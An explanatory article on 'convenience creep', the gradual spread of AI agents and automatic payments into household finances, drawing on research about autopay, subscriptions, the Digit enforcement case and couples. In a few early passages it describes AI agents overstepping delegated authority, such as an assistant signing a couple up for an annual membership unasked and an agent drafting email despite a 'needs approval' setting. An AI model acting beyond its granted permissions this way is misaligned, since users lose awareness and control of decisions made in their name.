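# Convenience creep in AI assistants: how gradual delegation affects oversight of household money and home life

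## What convenience creep is and when it differs from sensible delegation

Convenience creep is the spread of everyday automation, through small and individually reasonable steps, into areas people did not intend to hand over. It concerns ordinary household business such as shopping, bills, insurance, heating and the family calendar. AI agents have made it more pressing because they can act towards a user's goal as well as give answers, for example by logging in, buying or cancelling.

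Suppose a couple asks an assistant to keep their shopping list. This works well, so after a month they let it reorder whatever runs out, such as milk, detergent and cat food. When their usual shop has no detergent, they tell the assistant to get it wherever it is cheapest, and from then on the assistant picks the shop. One of those shops delivers free to members, so the assistant switches the couple's monthly membership to an annual one, which lowers the cost of each order. The couple find out from a bank statement. They never decided to let the assistant sign them up for annual contracts. Each earlier step was a sensible way to solve a small problem, and even the annual membership may have saved them money.

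"Convenience creep" is not an established technical term, but it is related to better-known ones. "Function creep" is the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but nobody had analysed it, and defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. "Delegation creep" is closer in meaning. The Decision Lab's *Why do we keep handing more decisions to AI?* uses it for the steady drift from delegating low-stakes tasks to delegating judgement, mostly at work. For example, a manager who has used AI to rephrase feedback starts asking it to suggest performance ratings. Convenience creep is roughly the same drift at home, where there is no compliance department to monitor it.

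Koops also points out that "function creep" is a pejorative term for a change. The same is true of "convenience creep", so we need a way to tell when the criticism is fair.

### The ladder of authority

Delegation means letting a person or system carry out a task, or make a decision, on one's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that it involves more than splitting up work, since authority and responsibility move along with the task. How much authority moves varies a great deal, and for household purposes four rungs are enough:

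1. Advice. The assistant answers questions using what the user tells it.
2. Read-only access. It can see accounts or data but cannot change anything or move money.
3. Action with approval. It prepares a purchase or a cancellation, then stops until the user agrees.
4. Action without approval. It goes ahead, and the user learns of it afterwards or not at all.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base a similar scale on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before every purchase. So better AI does not by itself give a household's assistant more autonomy. The user or the company that sets the defaults makes that change.

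The move is easy to miss because many permissions are standing permissions, which stay in force until someone withdraws them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Even with "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking or notifying the user, and users could prevent this only by revoking access to the tool. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users could not withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder, and an old session still had that permission when they reopened it. ChatGPT's chat mode, by contrast, asked users to approve every action that a permission covered and gave them no way to approve actions in advance. Constant asking is not necessarily safer, because it may be one reason users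 look for auto-approval, the setting that lets an agent skip the approval step. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people swamped by prompts granted more than they should.

A standing permission can also expand without the user approving anything new. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls this failure "overextension of delegated authority".

An assistant's level of autonomy does not by itself determine how worried to be. An assistant that, without asking for approval, reorders milk has the same level of autonomy as one that cancels the home insurance. Tomašev and colleagues say oversight should also depend on how serious a failure would be, how hard the result is to verify and whether anyone can undo it.

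### What a household can lose

A household may lose autonomy, the power to make its own decisions for its own reasons. It may also lose awareness of what an assistant does in its name, and accountability, the ability to establish who decided something, who must answer for it and who bears the loss.

In practice, awareness, autonomy and accountability can be affected separately. The couple with the annual membership were unaware of it for some weeks, but if they could cancel on the evening they found out, they lost little autonomy. If the shop refuses a refund, the problem is accountability, because it is unclear whether they authorised the membership when they said "wherever it is cheapest".

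Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, contrast delegating to an AI model with delegating to a doctor or lawyer, whom a client can challenge and who carries professional responsibility. They warn that with a language model there may be no liability and no recourse. That is too strong for purchases, where a shop or bank may still owe the customer something. The Decision Lab describes a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little real control over. An approval step can create this problem, because someone who taps "approve" on the fortieth request of the week has formally made a decision, even if they had little real control over it.

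### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything an assistant does, and it would be a waste of the assistant to try. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of an error, d the chance that the check catches it, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant makes a mistake 2% of the time, a check catches 80% of mistakes, and each check takes $1 worth of somebody's time. If a grocery mistake costs $20, checking the groceries prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.32, so it isn't worth the couple's time. If an insurance mistake costs $1,500, the same check prevents an average loss of $24. With these figures, a check is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $62.50.

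Convenience creep happens when people carry a habit of not checking from tasks where it is sensible to tasks where it isn't. The couple rightly stopped checking the groceries, but then they didn't check the insurance either.

The habit is hard to break because it can save money overall. In a year with 52 grocery orders and one insurance renewal, checking everything costs $53 and prevents about $41 of losses, so checking nothing is cheaper. Checking only the renewal is better than either, but a couple will miss that option if they ask only whether the assistant needs watching in general.

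In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) develop a fuller version of this calculation for employees. Their "verification surplus" multiplies the chance that the AI is wrong by the chance that a given amount of checking catches the error and by the value of correcting it, then subtracts the effort of checking. In their model, the best amount to delegate is usually everything or nothing, so a slight change in a person's skill or the AI's quality can make them switch abruptly from doing a job to delegating it, or from checking to not checking. Employees in the model also delegate too much, even without laziness or bias, because mistakes hurt the employer more than they hurt the employee. Something similar could happen in a home where one person runs the assistant and everyone lives with the results.

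The result depends heavily on two of the invented numbers, the first being the $1 cost of a check. Glancing at a grocery receipt may cost about that, but reading the exclusions in an insurance policy might take an hour. If the couple value that hour at $25, the check costs more than it is likely to save on average, even with $1,500 at stake. *The Checking Problem* (2026) considers the case in which the cost of checking, more than the frequency of error, limits what regulated firms can hand to AI. In that case, a tool whose work is fully reviewed saves money only where checking costs much less than doing the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow, because computing power lowers the cost of automating a task while verification still depends on scarce human expertise and, often, on waiting to see how things turn out. When a check is expensive, the couple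 have better reason to keep the decision themselves than to stop checking. They could also insist on something that makes checking quicker, such as the old and new policies side by side with the differences marked.

The 2% is also doubtful, because the couple do not know the error rate for insurance. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks how many clean checks in a row would justify giving up checking. At 95% confidence, the answer is roughly three divided by the error rate below which checking is no longer worthwhile. In the illustration, assuming the checks miss nothing, the groceries need about 47 clean orders, or about a year of weekly shopping, and the insurance needs about 3,600 clean renewals. Clean grocery orders do not count towards the insurance total, because the checks have to come from the same kind of task. A household can therefore learn from experience that it may stop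 checking the groceries, but it cannot learn this about the insurance within a lifetime.

In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses nearly five times as much as one who thinks it is ten times less reliable, provided the error rate is high enough that both still do some checking. The over-trusting worker also appears faster, because the timing ends before anyone finds the mistakes.

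### Automation complacency

Part of the reason people carry the habit over is probably automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely the longer it works without trouble. The idea comes from research on trained operators, especially pilots.

The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions, handling tracking and fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some people, while its reliability switched every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, though,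 people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

That last result is bad news for homes, where nobody's only task is to monitor the shopping assistant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. All this evidence comes from cockpits and control tasks, so whether people relax in the same way with AI assistants over months needs to be tested separately.

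Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) explain in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that complacency means monitoring less than some normative rate, and that moving one's attention elsewhere may be rational when the automation is highly reliable. The inequality above gives a household a rough version of that rate. By that standard, a household can ignore the groceries but would be complacent to ignore the insurance.

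### Telling creep from rational delegation

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, offer an unusually precise line between delegation that has gone wrong and delegation that has not. Theirs is a theory paper, and it describes an end state called "preference inversion", in which a person depends on AI and experiences the dependence as a preference. Three conditions must hold together:

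- the person prefers to go on delegating;
- the person can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard;
- the person discounts or denies the loss.

Someone who delegates rationally also prefers the help, because the assistant is better or quicker at the job, but they can still do the job themselves or have an accurate idea of what they have given up. A woman who finds insurance tedious but could compare two policies if she had to is delegating rationally when she hands the task over. So is her neighbour, who lost the ability years ago and says so. A third person, who insists they could do it at any time but has not done it for ten years and in fact cannot, shows preference inversion.

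However, these conditions alone identify creep too late, because they concern a person's skills, and creep starts earlier, with the scope of a permission. The couple with the annual membership lost a decision they never chose to give away, yet they do not meet two of the three conditions because they can still manage a membership and deny nothing.

So it is better to ask first whether anyone in the household decided to hand the task over, and whether anyone reconsidered how it was checked when the stakes rose. If both answers are yes, even a very large delegation is not creep. An example is a retired man who thought it over before letting an agent pay every bill, and who still reads the monthly statement. If either answer is no, this is convenience creep, and the three conditions then help to show how hard it would be to take the task back.

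### Is most of it harmless?

In writing on AI safety, "gradual disempowerment" is the prospect that people lose their influence over economies and governments without an AI takeover, because AI systems come to do the work that used to make people necessary. In a darker reading of convenience creep, the same idea can be applied to a single user. Each good result makes the assistant look more reliable and doing the job oneself look less worthwhile. The user then practises less, which increases the assistant's advantage the next time. This cycle depends on good service, since the user would soon stop delegating to an assistant that kept making mistakes.

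*The Comfort Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the individual steps "micro-hand-offs". In its toy model, someone who delegates 3% of a skill each day and practises 1% ends up at about a quarter of their peak ability. That figure follows from the model's assumptions and was not measured.

A very old reply to this is that handing over small jobs is what tools are for. Plato had Socrates complain that writing would make people forgetful, and calculators drew similar complaints. Margondai and colleagues answer that AI replaces judgement, whereas a calculator replaced only arithmetic, that companies design commercial assistants to maximise their use, and that a personalised assistant builds a model of its user while the user practises less. The point about judgement is weak for many household tasks, such as reordering detergent, which require little of it, but it gets stronger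 as the same assistant moves on to insurance and savings. The point about incentives is stronger from the start, particularly when the company behind the assistant also runs the shop.

The evidence for lasting harm is thin. Margondai and colleagues cite heavy GPS users with poorer spatial memory, and doctors who found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after months of routine AI help. They call the overall pattern "convergent rather than conclusive", and neither example involves household money. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use the word "delegation" only when someone uses an AI's answer in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought, and they concede that existing studies do not show this to be widespread. Most of those studies measured intentions or self-reported use.

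They also argue that delegation should be judged against what it replaces. AI advice can bring expertise to people who could not otherwise afford it and can improve poor decisions. If a household regularly forgets its bills, automating them replaces late fees rather than careful deliberation.

It is thus much easier to believe that successful delegation leads to more delegation than that it leaves people worse off in the long run. A person could be fairly sure of the first claim, think the second is probably false, and still think it worth comparing insurance policies by hand every other year.

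## Automatic bill payments, renewals and savings transfers

Households let software move their money long before AI assistants existed. Once someone sets up a direct debit, leaves a card number with a streaming service or installs a savings app, payments go out without anyone approving each one. Economists have long studied these arrangements, using records of what people did before and after they stopped paying by hand.

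These arrangements differ in how much they take over from the household. An automatic electricity payment covers whatever the bill comes to. A subscription that renews automatically also continues the purchase unless someone cancels it. The savings app Digit, which an American regulator fined in 2022, even calculated how much money to take from each user's account and when.

### Electricity and water bills

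People who pay their electricity bill automatically don't have to look at the total, as they would if they paid by hand, and may gradually come to think of electricity as cheaper than it is. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, tested whether such people use more electricity. "Salience" means how much a price stands out to the person paying it.

The records came from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina. According to Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015), they covered 1994 to 2010 and included more than 14 million monthly household bills, 13% of them from customers enrolled in automatic payment. Sexton compared the change in electricity use when customers enrolled with the change over the same period among customers who did not enroll. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of factors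 that stay constant, such as house size, and factors that affect everybody, such as a hot summer.

Enrolment in automatic payment raised household electricity use by 4.0%. It raised business use by as much as 8.1%, although businesses might be expected to watch their costs more closely. Sexton also found that budget billing, which spreads a low-income customer's costs evenly over the year, raised use by 6.7%. A customer on budget billing may well look at every bill, but the amount due no longer shows what last month's air conditioning cost.

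The comparison could mislead because people may switch to automatic payment when their lives change. A new baby, for instance, might prompt the switch and also mean more laundry and heating, and difference-in-differences can't separate the two effects if they happen together. *The Effect of Financial and Social Incentives on Water Conservation* (Lott, 2017), a dissertation on households around Reno, Nevada, addresses part of this problem. It found that automatic payment raised water use by 2–3% and paperless billing raised it by 1%. The effect did not differ significantly between cheap and expensive homes, so rising incomes are an unlikely explanation. A change such as a new baby could still explain the increase, but the same pattern has now appeared at two utilities that operate in different states and sell different things.

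Lott also found that while the utility was asking customers to save water voluntarily during a drought, those on automatic payment used an additional 6% compared with other customers. Besides losing sight of the price, these households seem to have stopped noticing the utility's other messages.

If a household's electricity bill would be $1,500 a year when paid by hand, using 4% more adds $60, but the household also gets something for the money, such as a cooler bedroom. Suppose people cut their use by 2% when the price rises by 10%, which is an invented but plausible figure. A household that uses 4% too much is then behaving as though electricity were 20% cheaper than it is. The first extra unit is worth almost its full price to the household and the last is worth about 80% of it, so the extra electricity is worth roughly $54 and the household is about $6 worse off. If the extra use is an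 air conditioner running in an empty house, however, the household loses the full $60. Sexton's data don't show which case is more common.

A rise in consumption is not always a sign of harm. Wichman (2017), in *Information Provision and Consumer Behavior*, found that water customers used 3.5–5% more water after their utility moved them from a bill every two months to a bill every month. Wichman argues that infrequent bills had distorted their idea of price and quantity, and that better information made them better off. By contrast, *Dynamic Salience with Intermittent Billing* used hourly smart-meter readings and found that households cut their electricity use by 0.6–1% after a bill arrived. A bill can therefore raise or lower consumption, depending on what the household wrongly believed before, and automatic payment makes it easier for that mistaken belief to last.

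Sexton suggests adding a small approval step. At least once a month, the customer would have to open an email, click through to a website or read a text message before the payment went through. This would remind customers of the price, but anyone who overlooked the message would pay late, and many people choose automatic payment to avoid late payments.

Making the information available may do very little alone. *Scaling Digital Technologies* tested two additions to a utility's mobile app. One showed households their current price tier on a live graph, and the other showed their bill so far. Neither reduced electricity use on average, although the experiment was large enough to detect a change of 1%. The additions did not get more households to use the app either, and people who have stopped opening their bills seem unlikely to check a live graph of prices.

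### Automatic minimum payments on credit cards

Customers can set automatic credit card payments to cover the full balance, a fixed sum or only the minimum due. The minimum is tempting for people who worry about forgetting, because it ensures they never miss a payment and they can still pay more by hand whenever they have the money.

Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021), in *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, studied the effect of switching to automatic minimum payments, using a 10% sample of UK cardholders from 2013 and 2014. Among cards that switched, the share of payments missed each month fell from about 12% to 1%, and the remaining misses were mostly because the bank account was empty. This is a large benefit, since a missed payment brings a fee and a mark on the customer's credit record.

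But customers also paid extra less often after the switch. The share of payments at the minimum rose from about 19% to 52%. They could still pay more by hand before the due date, and the automatic payment then didn't go out that month. They kept full authority over the card, but nothing prompted them each month to decide how much to pay.

To estimate how much of the change was due to the switch itself, Sakaguchi and colleagues matched 3,311 switching cards with 3,239 very similar cards that did not switch. The matching used balances, spending, interest rates and several other characteristics, and the comparison ran from six months before the switch to six months after. The two groups' repayments moved together until the month of the switch. Then the switchers' repayments fell by about 40%, or £148 on average. (The estimate is a coefficient of about −0.4 on the logarithm of the repayment.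 Strictly, that is a fall of a third, because e<sup>−0.4</sup> is 0.67.)

In a rough calculation with an illustrative late fee of £12, going from 12% missed payments to 1% saves a cardholder about £16 a year. If they also repay £148 less each month, at an illustrative interest rate of 1.5% a month, the growing balance adds about £147 of interest in the first year. In a more careful 24-month simulation, Sakaguchi and colleagues also found higher total costs among the switchers, even after counting the late fees they avoided. Without automatic minimum payments, cards that used them at any time in the data would have incurred about 19.8% less in interest and fees, a saving equal to 8.4% of all the interest and fees in the UK credit card market.

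People may choose the minimum because they expect to be short of money, in which case the low repayments would have come anyway. To test this, the researchers tried two other comparisons. In the first, they used the rate of switching in a cardholder's postcode district to predict whether that person would switch, on the theory that people pick up the habit from their neighbours. This gave a somewhat larger effect, but it would mislead if a local event, such as a factory closing, led people both to switch and to repay less. In the second, which is more persuasive, they looked at customers whom lenders had probably encouraged to switch by offering refunds, and found that repayments fell among them too. The size of the effect is still uncertain, but it is hard to attribute all of it to people expecting to be short of money.

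Automatic minimum payments on credit cards are a simple form of convenience creep. Cardholders set them up so they don't have to remember the due date, but in many cases the setting also determines how fast they pay off their debt. In the UK, the minimum payment is normally the month's interest and fees plus 1% of the balance, subject to a small fixed floor. A debt that shrinks by 1% a month takes almost six years to halve.

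Companies influence how many people give permission for automatic payments, although no company here exceeded that permission. Wang (2024), in *To Pay or Autopay?*, studied an American credit card serviced by a financial technology company. Because the company's practices changed sharply, she could compare similar customers who did and did not receive a prompt to enrol. The prompt accounted for half of all enrolment in automatic payment, and customers who enrolled when they opened the account tended to stay enrolled. In an interview with the Gies College of Business (2024), Wang described such a prompt as one more screen on a phone and said that it raises enrolment from 20% of people to 40%.

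Wang's results are also good evidence for automatic payment. Automatic payment raised the likelihood of a customer making at least the minimum payment by 20 to 29 percentage points, more than doubling the rate. For someone who would otherwise miss half their payments, avoiding those misses matters more than the extra £50 they might have paid in a good month. Sakaguchi and colleagues studied people who already rarely missed a payment, and who therefore had less to gain from automation and more to lose.

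Setting the automatic payment to the full balance avoids both the late fee and the interest. This works for people who reliably have the money. For others, it may empty the bank account just before the rent is due, so automatically paying only the minimum is a reasonable precaution.

Sakaguchi and colleagues tried gentler fixes in an online experiment, in which 699 people in the UK said how much they would repay of an imaginary £977 bill. Asking first whether they wanted to pay in full raised the average repayment from £438 to £545. Another prompt, shown only to the 106 people who had chosen to pay little, set out what it would take to clear the debt in one, two or three years, and 78 of them raised their payment. The bill was imaginary, however, and results with real money appear to be worse. In Chicago Booth's *Why automatic minimum payments lead mounting credit card debts*, Benedict Guttman-Kenney,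 one of the researchers, discusses related work in which nudges failed to change economic outcomes. He thinks this leaves regulators with a hard choice between restricting customers' options and doing nothing.

### Subscriptions that renew themselves

A household doesn't really have to decide whether to keep buying electricity, but it might not want to keep a streaming service, which automatic renewal continues every month unless someone cancels. Researchers cannot tell from payment records whether a person forgot about a subscription or loves it.

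Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used payment card replacements to distinguish customers who choose to renew from those who renew by doing nothing. When a card expires or gets lost, the replacement has new details, and the customer usually has to enter them to keep a subscription. That month, a customer who does nothing loses the subscription instead of renewing it. If customers were already deciding every month whether to renew, replacing the card should make little difference to how many stay subscribed.

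Data from a large American payment card network showed that ten subscription services lost subscribers much faster when payment cards were replaced. The services, which the researchers could not name, were in entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. In an ordinary month, a service lost about 2% of its original subscribers. Around a card replacement it lost about 8% a month, and one service lost more than 30% in all. The drop was much the same whether the new card came 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

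To check whether people had just moved their spending to another card, Einav and colleagues looked at purchases unrelated to subscriptions, and found that spending on groceries and petrol recovered completely. Some customers who lapsed may still have wanted the service and not got round to entering the new card number. But only about a fifth of all accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back within the 25 months of the study.

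To estimate what this pattern is worth in money, the researchers built a simple model. Each month a subscriber's enjoyment of the service drifts up or down. With probability λ, they consider whether to keep the service, and they cancel if it is no longer worth its price. Otherwise it renews. The researchers assumed that every subscriber considers this in the month when a new card arrives, then found the λ that best fits each service's records.

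The average λ was 0.18, so a typical subscriber makes an actual decision in fewer than one month out of five. A person who stops valuing a service will make an average of (1 − λ)/λ unwanted payments before noticing, provided they don't start valuing it again first. With λ at 0.18, that is about four and a half payments, or $68 for a service that costs $15 a month. For the service with the least attentive customers, λ was about 0.045, which gives about 21 unwanted payments, or roughly $320 at the same price.

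Inattention raised the sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what the same subscribers would have paid if fully attentive, but the increase varied widely between services. One service gained only 14%, because its subscribers stayed for 23.8 months and would have stayed for 20.4 if fully attentive. Another gained 230%, because its subscribers stayed for 14.2 months and would have stayed for only 3.9. Most of the second service's revenue therefore came from people who would have cancelled earlier if they had been paying attention.

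The same records could also be explained by subscribers knowing what they are paying for but finding it a nuisance to cancel. Under that explanation, the sellers' gain is even larger, at about 120%. Einav and colleagues can't separate the two explanations with their data, though they think inattention is probably more important. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average respondent's true spending was more than three times their first guess.

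A forgotten subscription is a loss of awareness, which a list of current subscriptions would fix. A list won't help if the cancellation page leads in circles, because the household then knows what is happening but has lost some of its autonomy. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the paper, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain likewise says that the right remedy depends on why people fail to cancel. He also restates the paper's main finding, that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers.

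The 87% figure calls for some caution because it takes the people who signed up as given. If they expected to forget, they would have been warier of signing up, and Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment with a European newspaper in which fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically. So people partly anticipate their own inattention. Einav and colleagues also hold prices fixed, but a company that could no longer count on forgetful customers might charge everyone else more.

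The burden was heavier for the 1.4% of cardholders who had ever used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow that Einav and colleagues treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. These customers were less attentive, and the revenue effect among them was 75% larger on average. The researchers found no meaningful differences by neighbourhood.

One remedy would require subscribers to confirm periodically that they want to continue, and end the subscription if they did nothing. Requiring this every six months would remove about 45% of the extra revenue that sellers earn from inattention. Requiring it every month would remove all of it, but would bring back the repeated decisions that automatic renewal is meant to spare people. Six months is a sensible compromise, and households can adopt it without waiting for a law by scheduling two dates a year to review their card statement.

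Until now, an expiring card has served as an accidental approval step, though most people probably thought of it as a nuisance. Einav and colleagues mention that some merchants may be able to update card details automatically. This is convenient for customers who want to keep the service, but those who have forgotten about it lose their best chance of finding out that they are still paying.

### Digit and the savings algorithm

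Users of the savings app Digit could not know in advance how much it would take, whereas electricity customers and subscribers can look up a bill or a price. Hello Digit launched the app in February 2015 as a way to "save money without thinking about it". Users had to give it access to their current account, and an algorithm analysed the account's history to decide when to move money out and how much. These transfers, called "autosaves", went into accounts held in Digit's name for the users' benefit. The money went towards a goal such as a holiday or into a default "Rainy Day Fund".

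On the ladder of authority, this is action without approval, with an amount that changes each time. The main danger is an overdraft. If the app takes $80 on Tuesday and the phone bill arrives on Wednesday, the account may go below zero and the bank may charge a fee. Digit told customers that it "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee", under which it would pay the fee if it made a mistake.

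Digit's guarantee mattered more than an ordinary advertising slogan because it gave users who believed it good reason to stop watching their accounts. The company had promised to cover the losses they might have prevented by watching.

In August 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, which enforces federal consumer finance law, found that the promises were false. The autosaves routinely caused overdrafts, and complaints about them reached the company daily. Since 2017 it had received nearly 70,000 requests for reimbursement, and it often refused them. A law firm's summary, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company to resolve alleged UDAAP* (2022), adds that Digit knew from the beginning that its algorithm could not predict precisely how much was safe to take. (UDAAP stands for "unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts or practices".)

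The refusals followed a policy. NAFCU's *Algorithmic Action* (2022), a compliance article from an American credit union association, explains that Digit reimbursed each user for at most two overdrafts. It also turned down people who had disconnected their bank account or cancelled the service because of an overdraft. So a customer who noticed the problem and sensibly stopped the app lost the right to a refund.

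Vixio's *Hello Digit, Goodbye Savings* (2022) reports Digit's own estimate that the service caused overdrafts for about 1–2% of users. Most users probably never had any trouble. But an overdraft requires a nearly empty account, so the errors were probably concentrated among the users with the least money, who were also the most likely to run into the limit of two. Rohit Chopra, then the CFPB's director, said that Digit had presented itself as a tool for people who had trouble saving on their own.

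When Digit introduced a monthly fee in 2017, it told customers that it would no longer make money from the interest on their savings. The CFPB found that Digit continued to keep a significant amount of that interest. Vixio quotes the company as promising users 1% a year on their savings. The fee was $5 a month, so a user needed an average balance of $6,000 for the 1% to cover it. Users could have worked that out themselves, but they had no practical way to find out how much a pooled account in another company's name was earning.

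The order fined Digit $2.7 million and required it to pay the refunds it had wrongly refused, which CFPB's *Hello Digit, LLC* puts at a minimum of $68,145. The fine was about 40 times that minimum. At $35 per overdraft, a common American fee, $68,145 would cover fewer than 2,000 overdrafts. By that measure, the proven loss from unpaid claims was modest for a service that received 70,000 requests, though the figure leaves out the time people spent asking and the fees of anyone who never noticed or never asked.

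A regulator was able to hold Digit accountable by comparing the company's specific promises with the complaints in its customer service files, but the order came more than seven years after the launch. An individual user with a $35 fee and a rejected claim had very little chance of proving the deception alone. The order dealt only with that deception. It did not settle who must pay in general when software moves money badly, a question that becomes harder with AI agents.

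Automatic saving can still be a good idea. According to Digit's website in 2022, the app had put aside more than $7.6 billion towards more than 14 million savings goals. That total doesn't measure how much the app helped, because some of the money would have stayed in people's accounts or gone into other savings anyway. But a person who had never managed to save, and who ended the year with a few hundred dollars and no overdrafts, got roughly what they wanted when they signed up.

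### Automatic enrolment and the case for not looking

Pensions are the strongest example in favour of automatic arrangements. Under automatic enrolment, an employer puts new staff into a retirement plan at a default contribution rate and lets them opt out. Staff previously had to fill in a form to join, and many never did. Sakaguchi and colleagues, reviewing research on defaults, report that automatic enrolment increases the number of employees with a pension.

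Automatic enrolment relies on the same inattention that keeps people paying for a forgotten subscription, but the money taken each month goes into the employee's own savings. Whether inattention is harmful depends largely on where the default sends the money. An employer or government that wants people to save will choose a different default from a company that earns money each time a customer fails to cancel.

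Even this default has side effects. Some employees who would have chosen to save more stay at the default rate, much as cardholders stay at the minimum payment. Sakaguchi and colleagues also cite evidence in their review that automatic enrolment can reduce other saving and increase debt, and they conclude that it is unclear whether it raises saving overall. For example, someone might put $100 a month into a pension and borrow an extra $40 on a credit card to make up for the smaller pay packet. The pension statement would show the full $100, although the person's net saving would have risen by only $60. There is good evidence that automatic enrolment increases the number of savers, but the long-run gain in wealth is probably smaller than pension records alone suggest.

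Automatic enrolment in a workplace savings plan suggests that losing a decision is not always a harm. It fails the first test for sensible delegation, because nobody in the household chose to hand over the decision about whether to save. Yet many employees are later glad they were enrolled, and they can leave the plan whenever they like. The contribution is also a known share of pay, so an employee who checks it once can tell what will be deducted next month, whereas Digit users couldn't tell what the app would take the next day.

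## Couples in which one partner handles the money

People delegated their finances to a husband or wife long before banks offered direct debits. A spouse can take over much more than a payment system can, from the electricity bill to the pension, and the other partner may go decades without making a financial decision. Researchers can therefore study couples to learn what happens to a person's financial knowledge once somebody else manages their money.

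One partner often takes over the money without any discussion, first paying a utility bill, later looking for a cheaper credit card, and some years after that choosing the investments. Interviewed in McCombs School of Business' *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*, the marketing researcher Adrian Ward advises couples to sit down and decide who should do the job and how involved the other person should stay. Couples who never have that conversation can experience convenience creep even without using any software.

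### How partners' knowledge diverges

*On a Need-to-Know Basis* (Ward and Lynch, 2019), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports a series of studies on couples in which one partner handles the money. In the main survey, people reported how long they had been with their partner and how much of the financial responsibility they carried, then answered 13 questions testing their financial knowledge. Their relationships had lasted between one month and 49 years. Eisenberg's *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions* reports that roughly 275 people were interviewed, all of them married, engaged or living together.

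Partners often started out knowing about the same amount about money. Ward and Lynch found that people with a lot of responsibility for the finances had higher financial literacy in longer relationships than in shorter ones, but people with little responsibility did not. Derek Tharp, a finance academic who reviewed the work for financial planners, adds that when couples split the responsibility equally, both partners seemed to learn a little over the years. People who handled all the finances themselves knew the most.

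A couple who leave all the financial decisions to one partner probably have a better-informed decision-maker than a couple who share them, and the other partner has more time for other things.

### Losing knowledge, or never gaining it

Someone who knows little about money after thirty years of marriage may have forgotten what they once knew or never learned much. They may also have known less than their partner from the start and let their partner handle the money for that reason, in which case delegation did them no harm.

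Ward and Lynch checked for that last possibility in a survey of new couples and found that financial knowledge did not predict who got the job. According to Ward, it went to the partner "who hated it the least" and who did less of the other work, such as laundry or the yard. However, Tharp points out that partners who wanted the job and felt able to find financial information were also more likely to have it. A person with those traits might have learned more about money even without the job.

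In one experiment, researchers gave people in new couples false feedback about how much their partner knew about money and health. People who believed their partner was good on health but bad with money were much more likely to learn and remember new financial information, even if they felt insecure about the subject. Because the researchers controlled the feedback, a pre-existing interest in money is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment shows that relying on someone can reduce learning in the short run, but it can't show how much knowledge a person misses over a marriage.

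The evidence that people lose knowledge is weaker. McCombs School of Business reports that some partners with very little responsibility may decline, and Tharp describes a decline among those with none. But in their abstract, Ward and Lynch claim only that low responsibility does not go with increases in financial literacy. Their data are cross-sectional, meaning that they compared people at different stages of a relationship and did not test the same people twice. Somebody married for 40 years is usually older than somebody married for two, and may have known less about money all along. Ward and Lynch did check whether the scores diverged because partners swapped roles or because the makeup of the sample changed over time, and concluded that neither explained the pattern.

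It therefore seems likely that people who leave the money to a partner don't learn to manage it, but it is less certain that they forget skills they already had. If the same is true of delegating to AI, a fifty-year-old who has always done their own accounts is at less risk from using an assistant than a twenty-year-old who has never done them.

### When the other partner has to decide alone

The gap in financial knowledge between partners may never matter while they stay together. Ward and Lynch tested its effects by asking partners to make financial decisions individually, such as choosing a car loan or a medium-term investment fund. The less involved partners made worse choices, even when they could read expert information first. Those who had handed over the most responsibility for the longest time were the least likely to read it. Ward and Lynch call this "double trouble" because these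 partners lack financial knowledge and also have difficulty acquiring it.

These were tasks in a study, however, and people who skipped the reading might do it if the loan were their own. A new widow has every reason to read the pension letters, but she may be in a poor state to do so. In *The business of death*, DiGiacomo, Lewis and colleagues (2015) interviewed 21 Australian widows over 65 and found that a heavy load of paperwork while grieving was a defining feature of the first months.

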